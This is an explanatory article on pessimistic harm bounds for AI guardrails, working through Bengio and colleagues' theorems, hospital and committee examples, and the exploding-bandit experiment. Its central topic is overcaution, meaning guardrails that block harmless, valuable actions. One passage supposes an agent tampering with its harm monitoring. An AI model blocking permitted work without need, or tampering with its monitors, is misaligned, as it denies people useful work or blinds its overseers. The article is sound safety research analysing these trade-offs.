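# The usefulness cost of pessimistic harm bounds for AI systems

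## Worst-case harm rules and what they can cost

A pessimistic harm bound is a deliberately cautious estimate of the probability that an AI system's action will do harm. The system calculates the probability of harm under each hypothesis about the world that the evidence leaves credible, then keeps the highest. If that figure exceeds a limit people set beforehand, the rule blocks the action. Researchers have proposed such rules because, unlike ordinary testing, they allow a mathematical statement about how likely the system is to do harm. But a credible hypothesis can still be false, and whenever a false one gives the highest figure, the system may forgo an action that would have been harmless and worthwhile.

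### A committee with one right member

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) introduce the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member holds a theory about how the world works. All the theories fit the available data equally well, but exactly one is correct, and nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, every member states a probability that it will lead to harm. Averaging these probabilities, which amounts to a vote with equal weights, works as long as the majority sides with the member who is right, but it can fail badly when that member is in the minority. To guarantee that it never underestimates the probability of harm, the committee has to use the highest probability any member gives, because the correct member's figure is among those stated and cannot exceed the highest.

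Suppose nine members of a committee put the probability of harm at one in a thousand, and a tenth, equally credible member puts it at 30 per cent. The average is about 3 per cent. With a 5 per cent limit on the probability of harm, the committee will go ahead if it averages the estimates but stop if it uses the highest one. If the tenth member is right, averaging allows an action with a 30 per cent chance of harm. But the odds are nine to one that the other members are right and stopping is a mistake.

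Real hypotheses are not equally credible, so we use Bayesian statistics to weight them. A *theory* is a hypothesis about how the world works that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Each theory starts with a weight, its *prior*. As data arrive, theories that gave the data a high probability gain weight, and those that gave them a low probability lose weight. The updated weight, the *posterior*, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability the theory gave to the data. A *guardrail* is a check that allows or blocks each action an AI system proposes, and the *harm threshold*, C, is the highest probability of harm it allows. The guardrail can compare C with the *posterior average*, which is the probability of harm averaged over all theories by posterior weight. Or it can discard theories whose weight has fallen too low and compare C with the *pessimistic harm bound*,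 which is the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the remaining *plausible set*.

Averaging is hard to fault when the weights are right and the possible losses are small, but its result depends heavily on the weights. Had the tenth member deserved a weight of 30 per cent instead of 10, the average would have risen from 3 per cent to 9 and the decision would have flipped, while the highest figure would have stayed the same. The worst-case rule requires only that the plausible set contain the true theory. This matters most for irreversible harms, because a designer who got the weights wrong has no later chance to correct them. Bengio and colleagues point out that the bounds still hold only with some probability, that a higher probability generally means a looser bound, and that the guarantee fails if the true theory had a prior of zero.

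Checking every action avoids having to judge a system in general from a few samples of its behaviour, as a developer must even after thorough testing before release. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's plain-language account, describes tests as spot checks that can prove there is a problem but can't rule one out, because the testers may have missed it or the system may have recognised the test.

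### From worst-case learning to harm bounds

Worst-case rules are older than the current worry about AI. They come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns a policy, or way of choosing actions. Most such methods aim for the best average result. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the average can mislead and offered an algorithm that looks for the policy with the best worst case. García and Fernández (2015) reproduce his example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Leaving aside a small term common to both, one policy earns 311 on average but only 44 at worst, while another earns 310 in both cases. An agent that maximizes the average chooses the first policy, gaining one unit of expected reward but risking a result more than 260 units lower than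 the second policy guarantees.

The worst-case rule is easy to accept there, because caution sacrifices only a single unit. The sacrifice is not always so small. Heger's algorithm keeps a value for each action in each situation and only ever revises it downwards, so one unlucky outcome permanently lowers an action's value, however rare that outcome is. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, judged the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive. A year later Chris Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm in a simulated world with a cliff, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling and its steps do not always go where it intends. Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that when the agent always took the action it rated best, it learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square. If every route might end in a fall,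 and the agent treats possible outcomes as certain, then its best choice is to fall at once and avoid the penalty for walking. When the agent sometimes acted at random while learning, it found a risky path very close to the edge. Gaskett concluded that this sort of pessimism suits little other than games against an opponent.

He also tried an algorithm that mixes the best and worst next steps in adjustable proportions. According to García and Fernández, an even mixture was still as pessimistic as Heger's algorithm, though the agent now reached the goal in some cases.

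Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite Gaskett's finding that such extreme pessimism does more harm than good. The warning is fair, but it applies only partly to harm bounds. Heger's rule assumes the worst *outcome* that can occur, while a harm bound uses the probability of harm given by the worst *theory* that is still credible. If every credible theory puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, the harm bound is one in a million, whereas Heger's rule treats the accident as certain. So a harm bound does not rule out an action merely because something could go wrong. The warning does apply when every option looks bad. In that situation, Gaskett's agent could no longer tell a sensible walk from a leap. A guardrail would block everything, and in the experiments of Bengio and colleagues the run then ends. Stopping is probably harmless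 for a program that sorts mail, but not for one that is flying an aircraft.

Around 2005, researchers including Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui began applying worst-case reasoning to theories of the world instead of outcomes. In work now called robust control of decision processes, they built policies for the worst case within a margin of error around the agent's model. Cohen and Hutter object that this work assumes the model is roughly right everywhere, including in disastrous situations. An agent could only learn this by entering the situations it is supposed to avoid.

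Cohen and Hutter's own pessimistic agent does not make this assumption. It ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and takes the highest-ranked ones until they cover a chosen share of the total, say 95 per cent. It then picks the policy whose worst-case expected reward across these models is highest. Raising the share admits more models and makes the agent more pessimistic. Since such an agent has little reason to try anything new, Cohen and Hutter let it defer decisions to a *mentor*, which is a human or a policy already known to be safe. They prove guarantees about both the agent's safety and its eventual performance. The agent is an idealisation, and they openly acknowledge that its generality makes it intractable.

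Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned this sort of thinking into a general programme. They define a guaranteed-safe system as having three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies a proof, or at least a numerical bound, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They support the programme with an example from engineering history. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. They contrast this with ChatGPT, whose makers evaluated it for months and whose users got round its precautions within a day of release. The comparison is a little generous to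 the programme, since the bridge builders had a tractable physical theory to find, and a world model for a general AI system would often have to cover human beings. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that difficulty and ask that the model represent its own uncertainty and, where feasible, err on the side of overestimating the system's effects. Overestimating effects makes the system less useful, although they expect such systems to remain competitive with AI that carries no guarantee.

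In a paper in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Bengio and colleagues propose a harm bound for the verifier. The posterior over theories serves as the world model, and harm is a yes-or-no event whose probability depends on the theory. The verifier compares the bound with a threshold. Developers do not need to write a formal rule against harm, but they do need a process that produces data about harm, and the paper leaves building that process to future work. The first open problem it lists is overcaution, specifically whether one can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it.

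Both lines of work have continued. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a successor to the pessimistic agent that yields to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls below a fixed level. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) outlines a guardrail that withholds an output when its predicted harm exceeds that of abstaining by more than a set margin. At least as outlined, the guardrail uses an approximation to the posterior average rather than the single most alarming theory. Comparing an output with abstention also helps when doing nothing is itself substantially risky, a case that is awkward for a fixed threshold.

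### Four ways to measure the cost

"Too cautious" can mean several things, and a system may do well on one measure and poorly on another.

The most direct measure is the rate of *false blocks*, which is the share of acceptable actions that the guardrail blocks. An action is acceptable if its true probability of harm is below the threshold. The share of blocks that are mistaken can be much higher than this rate. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 acceptable actions and 10 dangerous ones, and the guardrail blocks all 10 dangerous actions and 20 acceptable ones. The rate of false blocks is 2 per cent, but two in three blocks are mistakes. Someone who looks only at the log of blocked actions will therefore think the guardrail is much worse than it is. Calculating either figure exactly requires knowing the true probability of harm, which in practice is possible only in simulations.

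Another measure is the reward lost relative to a guardrail that knows the true theory. Bengio and colleagues include such a guardrail in their experiments and call it "cheating", since no real system could have it. It applies the same threshold to the true probability of harm, so it blocks exactly the actions that are too dangerous. The comparison therefore isolates the reward lost from not knowing which theory is true, apart from any lost by blocking actions that are truly too dangerous. A lax guardrail can also lose reward, because an early disaster ends the run, so the reward has to be read alongside the number of disasters. Bengio and colleagues report both quantities but not the rate of false blocks.

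When a system has a mentor, a loss of usefulness can occur without any loss of reward. A system that hands every decision to a competent human will match the human's results but save nobody any work. The third measure is therefore the share of decisions handed to the mentor. It matters over the whole period of use, because a share that falls to zero in the long run may still be very large in the first year.

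The last measure is the evidence needed before the guardrail first allows an action. Say the committee in the earlier example dismisses any member whose weight drops below 1 per cent. Each harmless trial of the disputed action cuts the odds on the tenth member's theory by about 30 per cent, so it takes seven harmless trials in a row to bring that member's weight from 10 per cent to under 1. That is a small number, but the committee has forbidden the action, so the trials have to come from elsewhere, such as a mentor who takes the action or records of other people who did. If no such source exists, and the tenth theory matches the others on everything except the forbidden action, the guardrail will never allow the action.

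Of the four, the rate of false blocks is the easiest to quote and probably the easiest to misread, because it counts all actions equally. Suppose a family makes 500 honest card payments in a year and the bank's fraud check blocks five of them, a rate of 1 per cent. If the five are grocery bills, the family can pay in cash with little trouble. But fraud checks flag unusual payments, so the five are more likely to include the deposit on a flat or a last-minute flight to a sick parent. If the ordinary payments average £20 and the blocked ones £2,000, the blocked payments make up about half of the year's spending, and the flight may matter more to the family than all the other payments.

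A worst-case harm rule can overestimate harm more for untried actions than for routine ones. Routine actions usually come with plenty of data, so credible theories give similar estimates of harm and the highest is not far from the truth. For an action that nobody has tried, the estimates can vary widely, and the rule still uses the highest. Cohen and Hutter describe discouraging novelty as the purpose of pessimism. Discouraging novelty reduces usefulness little in work where every blocked action has a familiar substitute that works about as well. In research, people would want an AI system largely for experiments and designs that nobody has thought of, so even a low rate of false blocks could take away most of its value.

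## How the bound is computed and why it blocks harmless actions

A worst-case guardrail uses each theory's posterior weight and the probability of harm the theory gives to the proposed action. Bengio and colleagues prove three bounds that use these numbers and can lead to opposite decisions about the same action. For example, an AI system in a hospital proposes giving a patient a common painkiller. The patient's records are consistent with three theories, and the hospital has set the harm threshold, C, at 0.01.

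| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient tolerates the drug | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Patient is mildly sensitive | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.00018 |
| Patient has an undetected allergy | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The posterior average is the sum of the last column, 0.00408. That is less than half of C, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the painkiller. Nearly three quarters of the sum comes from the allergy theory, although that theory has only 1 per cent of the weight.

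### The rule for independent data

The simplest bound, Proposition 3.3 in the paper, assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm and picks the theory with the largest product. It then compares that theory's probability of harm with the threshold C. In the hospital, the allergy theory has the largest product, 0.003. Its probability of harm is 0.3, thirty times the threshold, so the guardrail blocks the painkiller.

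The guardrail uses the weight to pick a theory but leaves it out of the comparison. It can do so because, with enough independent data, the true theory's weight becomes and remains higher than every rival's, as long as its prior was above zero and no two theories make identical predictions. From then on, the theory the guardrail picks cannot have more weight than the true one. Since the picked theory's weight multiplied by its probability of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory, its probability of harm must be at least as large too.

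The proposition gives no way to tell when a system has reached that point. Bengio and colleagues note that the logarithm of the odds between the true theory and a rival grows, on average, by a fixed amount per observation. This amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are, so a rival that predicts nearly the same data can take a very long time to rule out. Until the true theory is ahead, the rule can underestimate the danger. If the allergy theory's weight were 0.001 instead of 0.01, its product would be only 0.0003. The guardrail would then pick the tolerance theory and allow the drug, even for a patient who was allergic.

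Once the true theory has the most weight, any remaining errors overstate the harm, and they are largest for very safe actions. Suppose the patient tolerates the drug. The allergy theory gives a probability of harm 300 times as high as the tolerance theory does, so it determines the estimate until its weight falls below 1/300 of the tolerance theory's. For a drug a hundred times safer, its weight would have to fall below 1/30,000 of the tolerance theory's. The estimate also moves in jumps. Records of three earlier doses without a reaction would leave it at 0.3, and a fourth would bring it down to 0.001.

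### When earlier actions shape the data

An agent's data are seldom independent, because what it observes depends on what it has already done. Without independence, the true theory may never gain the most weight. Bengio and colleagues show instead that its weight is unlikely to fall below a fixed minimum. They choose a *failure allowance*, delta, which is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. With a probability of at least 1 − delta, the true theory's weight never drops below delta times its prior, however long the system runs. If the hospital's three theories began with equal priors and delta is 5 per cent, the minimum is one sixtieth, or about 0.017.

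The proof treats one divided by the true theory's weight as a share price, which rises when the weight falls. When the data come from the true theory, this price does not rise on average, so nobody can expect to profit by holding the share. If the price had more than a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, an investor could make an expected profit by buying at the start and selling at that level, which contradicts the premise. So there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the price ever rises twentyfold, which is the same event as the weight falling to a twentieth of the prior.

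In general, a better proof could not give a higher floor and so make the guardrail less cautious. Bengio and colleagues show why with a case in which the true theory gives the first observation a probability of only delta, while a rival theory treats it as certain. Both theories then predict the same coin flips. If the unlikely first observation occurs, a true theory that began with a small prior drops to about delta times that prior, and it never recovers because later flips cannot distinguish the two theories. A guardrail that has to cover such cases must keep taking into account theories with very little weight.

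The floor leads directly to a bound that Bengio and colleagues call weak (Proposition 4.3). To compute it, the guardrail takes the largest product of weight and probability of harm, then divides it by delta times the true theory's prior. For the painkiller, the bound is 0.003 divided by 1/60, or 0.18, so the guardrail blocks it.

The division makes the weak bound nearly useless for ordinary decisions. Even if further tests ruled out the sensitivity and the allergy, leaving all the weight on the tolerance theory, the bound would be 0.001 divided by one sixtieth, or 0.06. That is six times C, so no amount of evidence could clear this drug. With a thousand equally likely theories instead of three, the guardrail would multiply the risk by 20,000, and a settled risk of one in 10,000 would produce a bound of 2. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can far exceed 1, where it is uninformative.

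### The plausible set and the main bound

The paper's main bound restricts which theories count, which avoids the division. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight, from highest to lowest, and keeps a running total of the weights. A theory enters the plausible set if its weight is at least a fraction *alpha* of the running total, including its own weight. This fraction is the *plausibility cut-off*, and lowering it admits more theories. The bound is the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set.

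For the patient, the running totals are 0.90, 0.99 and 1. The tolerance theory is always in the set because it comes first in the list. The sensitivity theory makes up about 9 per cent of its running total, and the allergy theory 1 per cent. With alpha at 0.05, the set therefore contains only the tolerance and sensitivity theories, the bound is 0.002, and the guardrail allows the painkiller. Lowering alpha to 0.005 adds the allergy theory, which raises the bound to 0.3, and the guardrail blocks the painkiller.

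Proposition 4.5 shows that if alpha is smaller than delta times the true theory's prior, then with a probability of at least 1 − delta the bound is never below the true probability of harm. The proof uses the floor on the true theory's weight, which keeps that weight above alpha. Any theory with a weight of at least alpha enters the set, because the running total cannot exceed 1. The guarantee covers every action at every moment, so the failure allowance applies once to the whole life of the system and does not build up with each decision. Some of the bound's caution comes from the strength of this guarantee.

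The condition also shows that a hospital demanding more confidence may have to withhold the painkiller. With equal priors of one third, a cut-off of 0.05 requires a failure allowance above 15 per cent, while a cut-off of 0.005 requires only a little over 1.5 per cent. Keeping the allergy theory out of the set requires a cut-off, alpha, above 0.01, and therefore an allowance above 3 per cent. Given the same evidence about the same patient, a hospital that accepts a 5 per cent allowance can give the painkiller, but one that insists on 1 per cent cannot. At 5 per cent, the main bound is 0.002, compared with 0.18 for the weak bound.

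Assuming equal priors makes the calculation look better than it is. The condition depends on the prior of the true theory, which the designer cannot look up because nobody knows in advance which theory is true. If only 2 per cent of patients have the allergy and the prior reflects this, the cut-off must be below 0.001 to cover a patient who has it, with the same 5 per cent allowance. The designer has to decide how improbable a true theory the guarantee should cover. Covering a less probable one requires a lower cut-off, which lets in more false theories.

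A pessimistic bound can be lower than the posterior average. At a cut-off of 0.05, the bound is 0.002, less than half the average, because the rule has discarded the allergy theory while the average still counts it. If the hospital had set C at 0.003, the average would have blocked the painkiller and the worst-case rule would have allowed it. With a cut-off above one half, only the top-ranked theory remains, because the runner-up can never hold more than half of the running total. The bound is then that theory's prediction.

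### Why the highest figure overshoots

When the plausible set contains the true theory, the highest harm estimate in the set is too high if any other theory overstates the harm, and exactly right otherwise. An average can be too high or too low, but its overestimates and underestimates partly offset each other, which doesn't happen with a maximum. If the set also contains four false theories, each independently as likely to overstate the harm as to understate it, the chance that at least one overstates it is 15 in 16. If several do, the guardrail uses the largest overestimate. A designer may admit many more than four such theories.

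The guardrail also searches for the worst theory separately for each action, so it can block different actions because of theories that contradict each other. Say the hospital stocks two painkillers. One theory, with 98 per cent of the weight, is that the patient tolerates both. Another, with 1 per cent, is that the patient is allergic to the first drug only, and a third, also with 1 per cent, is that the patient is allergic to the second drug only. Using the same probabilities of harm as before, the average for each drug is about 0.004, and a guardrail that averages allows either. A worst-case guardrail with a cut-off of 0.005 blocks both, the first drug because of the second theory and the second drug because of the third. At least one of the drugs is acceptable under every theory, so a doctor who believed any one of them would treat the patient, but the guardrail leaves the patient in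 pain.

If 1,000 patients had the same records as the original one and the weights were right, about 990 of them would tolerate the drug or be mildly sensitive to it, with a true risk well below C. The other ten would be allergic, and about three of those would suffer harm. The small risks to everyone else would bring the total to roughly four harms. With a cut-off of 0.005, the guardrail would prevent those four harms by denying pain relief to all 1,000 patients, and about 990 of these refusals would be false blocks.

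Blocking the treatment is a very bad trade if the harm is a rash, but it might be reasonable if the harm is death, because four deaths can outweigh a great deal of pain relief. In terms of expected benefit, blocking is right when one harm is worse than losing the benefit of about 245 treatments. But a guardrail that averages across theories could reach the same decision if the hospital lowered the threshold C to 0.004, and people could then inspect the reason for the refusal. Setting the threshold to match the harm seems a better way to account for severity than relying on the most alarming theory.

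The case for the maximum is stronger when the weights cannot be trusted or when the data cannot correct them. Bengio and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which one theory defines harm as harm that occurs and another defines it as harm that the monitoring system records. The two theories make the same predictions while the monitoring works, so no amount of data collected then can favour the correct one. Their predictions differ only if the monitoring fails, for instance because the agent has tampered with it. An average would lower the correct theory's estimate of the harm from tampering in proportion to the prior weight on the mistaken theory. A worst-case rule would use the correct theory's estimate in full, provided that the cut-off is low enough to keep that theory in the set.

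### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated bandit, a problem modelled on a slot machine with several arms, each paying out at its own unknown average rate. Theirs has ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The agent starts by giving all the theories equal weight and updates the weights after every pull.

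If a single pull gives a reward above a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the run ends. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the average reward of the best arm, so that arm has a 50 per cent chance of exploding on every pull. The agent favours arms with higher expected rewards but still tries others. It is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an arm as one whose expected reward is two points lower. A run lasts at most 25 pulls, and before each one the guardrail removes the arms it rates as too dangerous. If it removes all ten, the run ends.

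Average rewards in this bandit are whole numbers, so the risks can take only a few values. The following table shows what the design implies for an agent that keeps pulling a single arm, in a bandit whose best arm has an average reward of 4. The total includes the reward from a fatal pull.

| Average reward of the arm | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance of explosion within 25 pulls | Expected total reward |
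|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | almost 100% | 8 |
| 3 | 16% | 99% | 19 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44% | 38 |
| 1 | 0.13% | 3% | 25 |
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0 |

A greedy agent does badly here, and so does an extremely cautious one. The best arm to pull repeatedly gives only half as much reward as the highest-reward arm. A useful guardrail has to keep the agent away from the two highest-reward arms while still letting it pull the mediocre ones.

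Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several values of C: the rule for independent data, the main rule at various cut-offs, the posterior average, and a "cheating" guardrail that knows the true theory. The cheating guardrail had no deaths when C was small enough. Although it never misjudged a risk, its death rate was moderately high at a C of 0.1, because C limits the risk of each pull and the risks accumulate. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 pulls with a 10 per cent risk each would kill the agent about 93 per cent of the time. The actual death rate is lower because rewards are whole numbers, so the most dangerous arm allowed at a C of 0.1 has a risk of 2.3 per cent.

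The posterior average performed almost as well as the cheating guardrail. Both had no deaths at small values of C, but at larger values the posterior average had slightly more deaths and earned somewhat less.

The main rule's results depended strongly on the cut-off, alpha. When alpha was close to 1, the rule hardly ever blocked anything, and the agent tended to die before it could collect much reward. The rule blocked almost everything when alpha was close to 0, so there were few deaths but little reward. Raising C did not help in that case, because the harm estimates were so inflated that they exceeded even a generous threshold. At intermediate values of alpha, the main rule performed about as well as the posterior average. The rule for independent data was about as conservative as the main rule with a low cut-off. Its assumptions also did not hold, because the agent's choices shape its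 data and some of the 1,024 lists make identical predictions.

The guarantee requires a very low cut-off, so the good results at middling cut-offs are less reassuring than they look. Each theory has a prior of one in 1,024, so the cut-off, alpha, must be below delta/1,024, where delta is the failure allowance. If delta is 5 per cent, alpha must be below about 0.00005. Any cut-off above roughly 0.001 carries no guarantee in this bandit. When the cut-off is low enough for the guarantee to hold, all 1,024 theories are in the plausible set before the first pull. For almost any arm, some of those theories make it one of the best-paying arms and therefore one of the most likely to explode.

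Evidence removes theories slowly compared with the length of a run. If a false theory and the true one differ by one point about the arm the agent pulls, each pull lowers the natural logarithm of the false theory's odds against the true one by 0.5 on average. Pushing the false theory below a cut-off of 0.00005 therefore takes about twenty such pulls, and a run allows at most 25. A difference of two points would take only about five pulls, but pulling an arm on which the two theories agree gives no evidence about which is right. Near-total blocking at low cut-offs was therefore to be expected, because the agent could learn so little in a run.

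Bengio and colleagues also tested the estimates directly by letting an agent pull arms at random for another 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no deaths, and recording how often the main bound exceeded the true probability of harm. In theory, this frequency is at least 1 − 1,024 × alpha. At large cut-offs this minimum is below zero, so any result would have met it, and the measured frequency was far above it. The overestimates would probably be worse in real use, because an agent whose guardrail removes most of the arms learns less than one that can pull them all.

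The most dangerous arm always has a true harm probability of 0.5, but at large cut-offs the bound usually underestimated it. This is probably because the most dangerous arm is by definition an extreme case, and a theory fitted to a few noisy rewards tends to underestimate how extreme such cases are. With only one or two theories in the set, nothing corrects for this. A designer who raises the cut-off to reduce false blocks may therefore lose protection against the most dangerous arm first.

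### What the bandit leaves untested

Bengio describes the experiments as toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations can be done exactly. With 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate the weight of each one, but a real system would have to approximate the weights and allow for its errors.

The comparison with the posterior average is also limited because the agent's prior was exactly right. Each run drew the hidden list at random from the same 1,024 possibilities, with the same equal chances, that the agent assumed at the start. These are the best possible conditions for averaging, and they remove the main reason to prefer a worst-case rule, which is protection against badly chosen weights. It is therefore unsurprising that a well-tuned worst-case rule only matched the average. A fairer test would give the agent a prior that strongly favours the wrong lists and check which guardrail kept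 it alive. A designer would want that result too, because this experiment only shows how much usefulness is lost to the worst-case rule when its protection isn't needed.

The result also depends on how reward and danger are linked in the bandit. High rewards cause the explosions, so the arms with the highest rewards are always the most dangerous, and a guardrail is right to remove them when C is 0.1 or less. It can then wrongly block only mediocre arms. In many real jobs the most valuable action is safe, so a false block could lose far more value than it ever does in the bandit. But real jobs often have a safe substitute of similar value, which the bandit rarely does. It is hard to say which effect would be larger in practice.

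Finally, the simulation ends the run when the guardrail has blocked every arm, which makes extreme caution look both safer and less useful than it might otherwise. A guardrail that blocks all ten arms before the first pull allows no harm, but the agent collects no reward. If the agent could wait, or watch someone else pull a few arms, it might learn enough to continue.

### Can anyone limit the overcaution?

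Bengio and colleagues do not solve the problem of overcaution, though they mention that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. Their theorems limit error in only one direction. A useless guardrail that reported a probability of harm of 1 for every action would satisfy the same inequality. The theorems do not include a matching result that the bound never, or only rarely, exceeds the true probability by more than a stated amount.

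No limit on overcaution can hold for every set of theories. A false theory may differ from the rest only about a forbidden action, as the committee's tenth member does, and no data can then remove it. A limit would need an extra assumption, perhaps that the system can observe harm, or that theories with similar records give similar estimates of harm. Such an assumption would exclude the cases where the worst-case rule is most valuable, such as tampering with the monitoring, which is probably why the problem is difficult.

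*G-CARB* (2026) gives a similar limit for another kind of guardrail, a gate that scores each step of an agent's work and stops the agent when the scores cross a calibrated threshold. If two outgoing emails produce exactly the same scores but one leaks private data the agent read earlier, the gate cannot tell them apart and has to let both through equally often. If one in ten emails with those scores leaks data and the permitted rate of harm is 1 per cent, the gate can let through at most a tenth of them, so it must stop at least 90 per cent of the harmless ones. If one in fifty leaks data, it must stop at least half of the harmless ones.

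No rule can avoid these false blocks without better information, whether it averages or assumes the worst. In the hospital case, the same calculation gives an average of 0.4 per cent of patients with those records suffering harm. This is below the permitted 1 per cent, so a lack of information does not force the guardrail to refuse anybody. All the false blocks in that case come from the decision to use the theory that predicts the most harm. Designers could make this comparison for any proposed guardrail to find out which false blocks they could remove at once by changing the rule and which they could reduce only with better data.

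Researchers have limited false interventions in a different setting. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* describes a filter for language models, which write text one small piece, or token, at a time. The filter removes tokens that fail a safety criterion, with an explicit bound on the probability that it intervenes unnecessarily. One adjustable threshold controls that bound, so a developer can accept more needless interventions to get safer output. In tests on several datasets, the filter balanced safety and helpfulness better than existing methods. However, limiting needless interventions is the easier half of the problem. Bengio and colleagues want both such a limit and a guarantee that the guardrail never underestimates harm.

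Bengio and colleagues' 2026 guardrail uses an average instead of the maximum, which removes one source of false blocks. But it also compares each output with abstaining, which could introduce another if the designer sets a strict trigger. The guardrail measures the difference in predicted harm in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a rise from one in a million to ten in a million counts as much as a rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. A strict trigger could therefore withhold an output whose risk is negligible by any ordinary standard, because abstaining is safer still.

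As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the exploding bandit experiment or a larger test of the same rules. The direct evidence on how much reward is lost by using these bounds still comes from one simulated slot machine with ten arms.

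## How the cost grows as the permitted harm shrinks

The harm threshold, C, limits the risk of a single action, but the people affected care about the combined risk of everything a system does. If each of T independent actions has a probability C of doing harm, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − C)^T. In the exploding bandit, a 10 per cent risk per pull therefore becomes a 93 per cent risk over 25 pulls.

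Suppose an AI system tidies the files on a company's servers, and harm means destroying an irreplaceable file. The company expects a million clean-ups and will accept a 1 per cent chance of any harm across all of them, so the risk from each clean-up can be at most about one in 100 million. A threshold of one in a million per clean-up would permit a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one such file.

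Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same effect in aviation. The usual requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini do not think the requirement unreasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

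The formula describes the worst case, in which every action is at the threshold. A guardrail could instead keep a running total of the harm bounds for the actions it allows, and stop when the total reaches 1 per cent. If only 100 of the million clean-ups were at all risky, each of those could have a limit near one in 10,000. But the bounds for the other 999,900 would have to total almost zero, and bounds that low require a lot of evidence.

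### Counting the harmless trials

Bengio and colleagues do not calculate how much evidence is needed to meet a given threshold, but their definitions allow a rough illustration. Assume that clean-ups are almost perfectly safe under the true theory, while a false theory puts their risk just above C. The two theories start with the same prior and otherwise agree. Assume also that trials are independent, that any harm is obvious, and that none occurs.

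Each harmless trial multiplies the false theory's odds relative to the true theory by about 1 − C, so after n harmless trials the odds are roughly e^(−Cn). If the true theory holds nearly all the posterior weight by then, the false theory leaves the plausible set when its odds fall below the cut-off, alpha. This takes about ln(1/alpha)/C trials. With the bandit's 1,024 equally weighted theories and a failure allowance, delta, of 5 per cent, the highest alpha that keeps the guarantee is about 0.00005. ln(1/alpha) is then about 10, so the guardrail excludes the false theory after about 10/C harmless trials.

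| Harm threshold, C | Actions that fit within a total risk of 1% | Harmless trials before the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 1 billion |

At one trial a second, the trials in the last row would take 32 years. For a job of any size, the company needs about a thousand harmless trials per clean-up. That figure is somewhat low, because a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails is hard to reconcile with a promise of 1 per cent total risk. If the company splits the 1 per cent equally between the failure allowance and the accumulated harm, it needs about 2,400 trials per clean-up.

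The threshold affects the number of trials far more than any other setting. Making the threshold C ten times smaller multiplies the number of trials by ten, while making delta ten times smaller adds only 23 per cent. Theories that predict less risk also take longer to rule out. With a threshold of one in a million, 28 harmless trials remove a theory that puts the risk at 30 per cent, but a theory that puts it just above one in a million takes 10 million trials to remove. For most of the wait, the only theories still blocking the action are those that put its risk barely above the threshold.

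The number of trials rises steeply as the true risk approaches the threshold. The Kullback–Leibler rate at which evidence accumulates implies that an action whose true risk is half of C takes about 6.5 times as many trials to clear. On average, about 32 of those trials would destroy a file, even though the action was acceptable by the company's own standard. In practice, a guardrail like this can clear only actions much safer than the threshold, perhaps ten times safer.

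The number of trials falls if the other 1,023 theories all treat clean-ups as safe and the data cannot distinguish between them. The false theory then starts with about a thousandth of the total weight, and its weight has to fall only by a factor of 20, which takes about 3/C trials. This is the statistical rule of three, under which n trials without an event give 95 per cent confidence that the event's rate is below 3/n.

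A guardrail that averages over theories would also need more evidence to meet a lower threshold. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no idea of the risk and sees n harmless trials should estimate the chance of harm on the next trial as 1/(n + 2). Getting that estimate below the threshold C takes about 1/C trials. So in the main example, pessimism multiplies the evidence needed by roughly ten, and the rest of the requirement comes from having to show that the harm is rare.

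### Why a blocked action stays blocked

All these calculations assume that somebody runs the trials, but the guardrail forbids the system to run them. A theory in which clean-ups destroy files, like that of the committee's tenth member, can therefore go unrefuted indefinitely, even if the system reads, copies and renames a billion files without mishap. Bengio and colleagues aim to give guarantees without potentially harmful exploration, which rules out the most direct way of testing such a theory.

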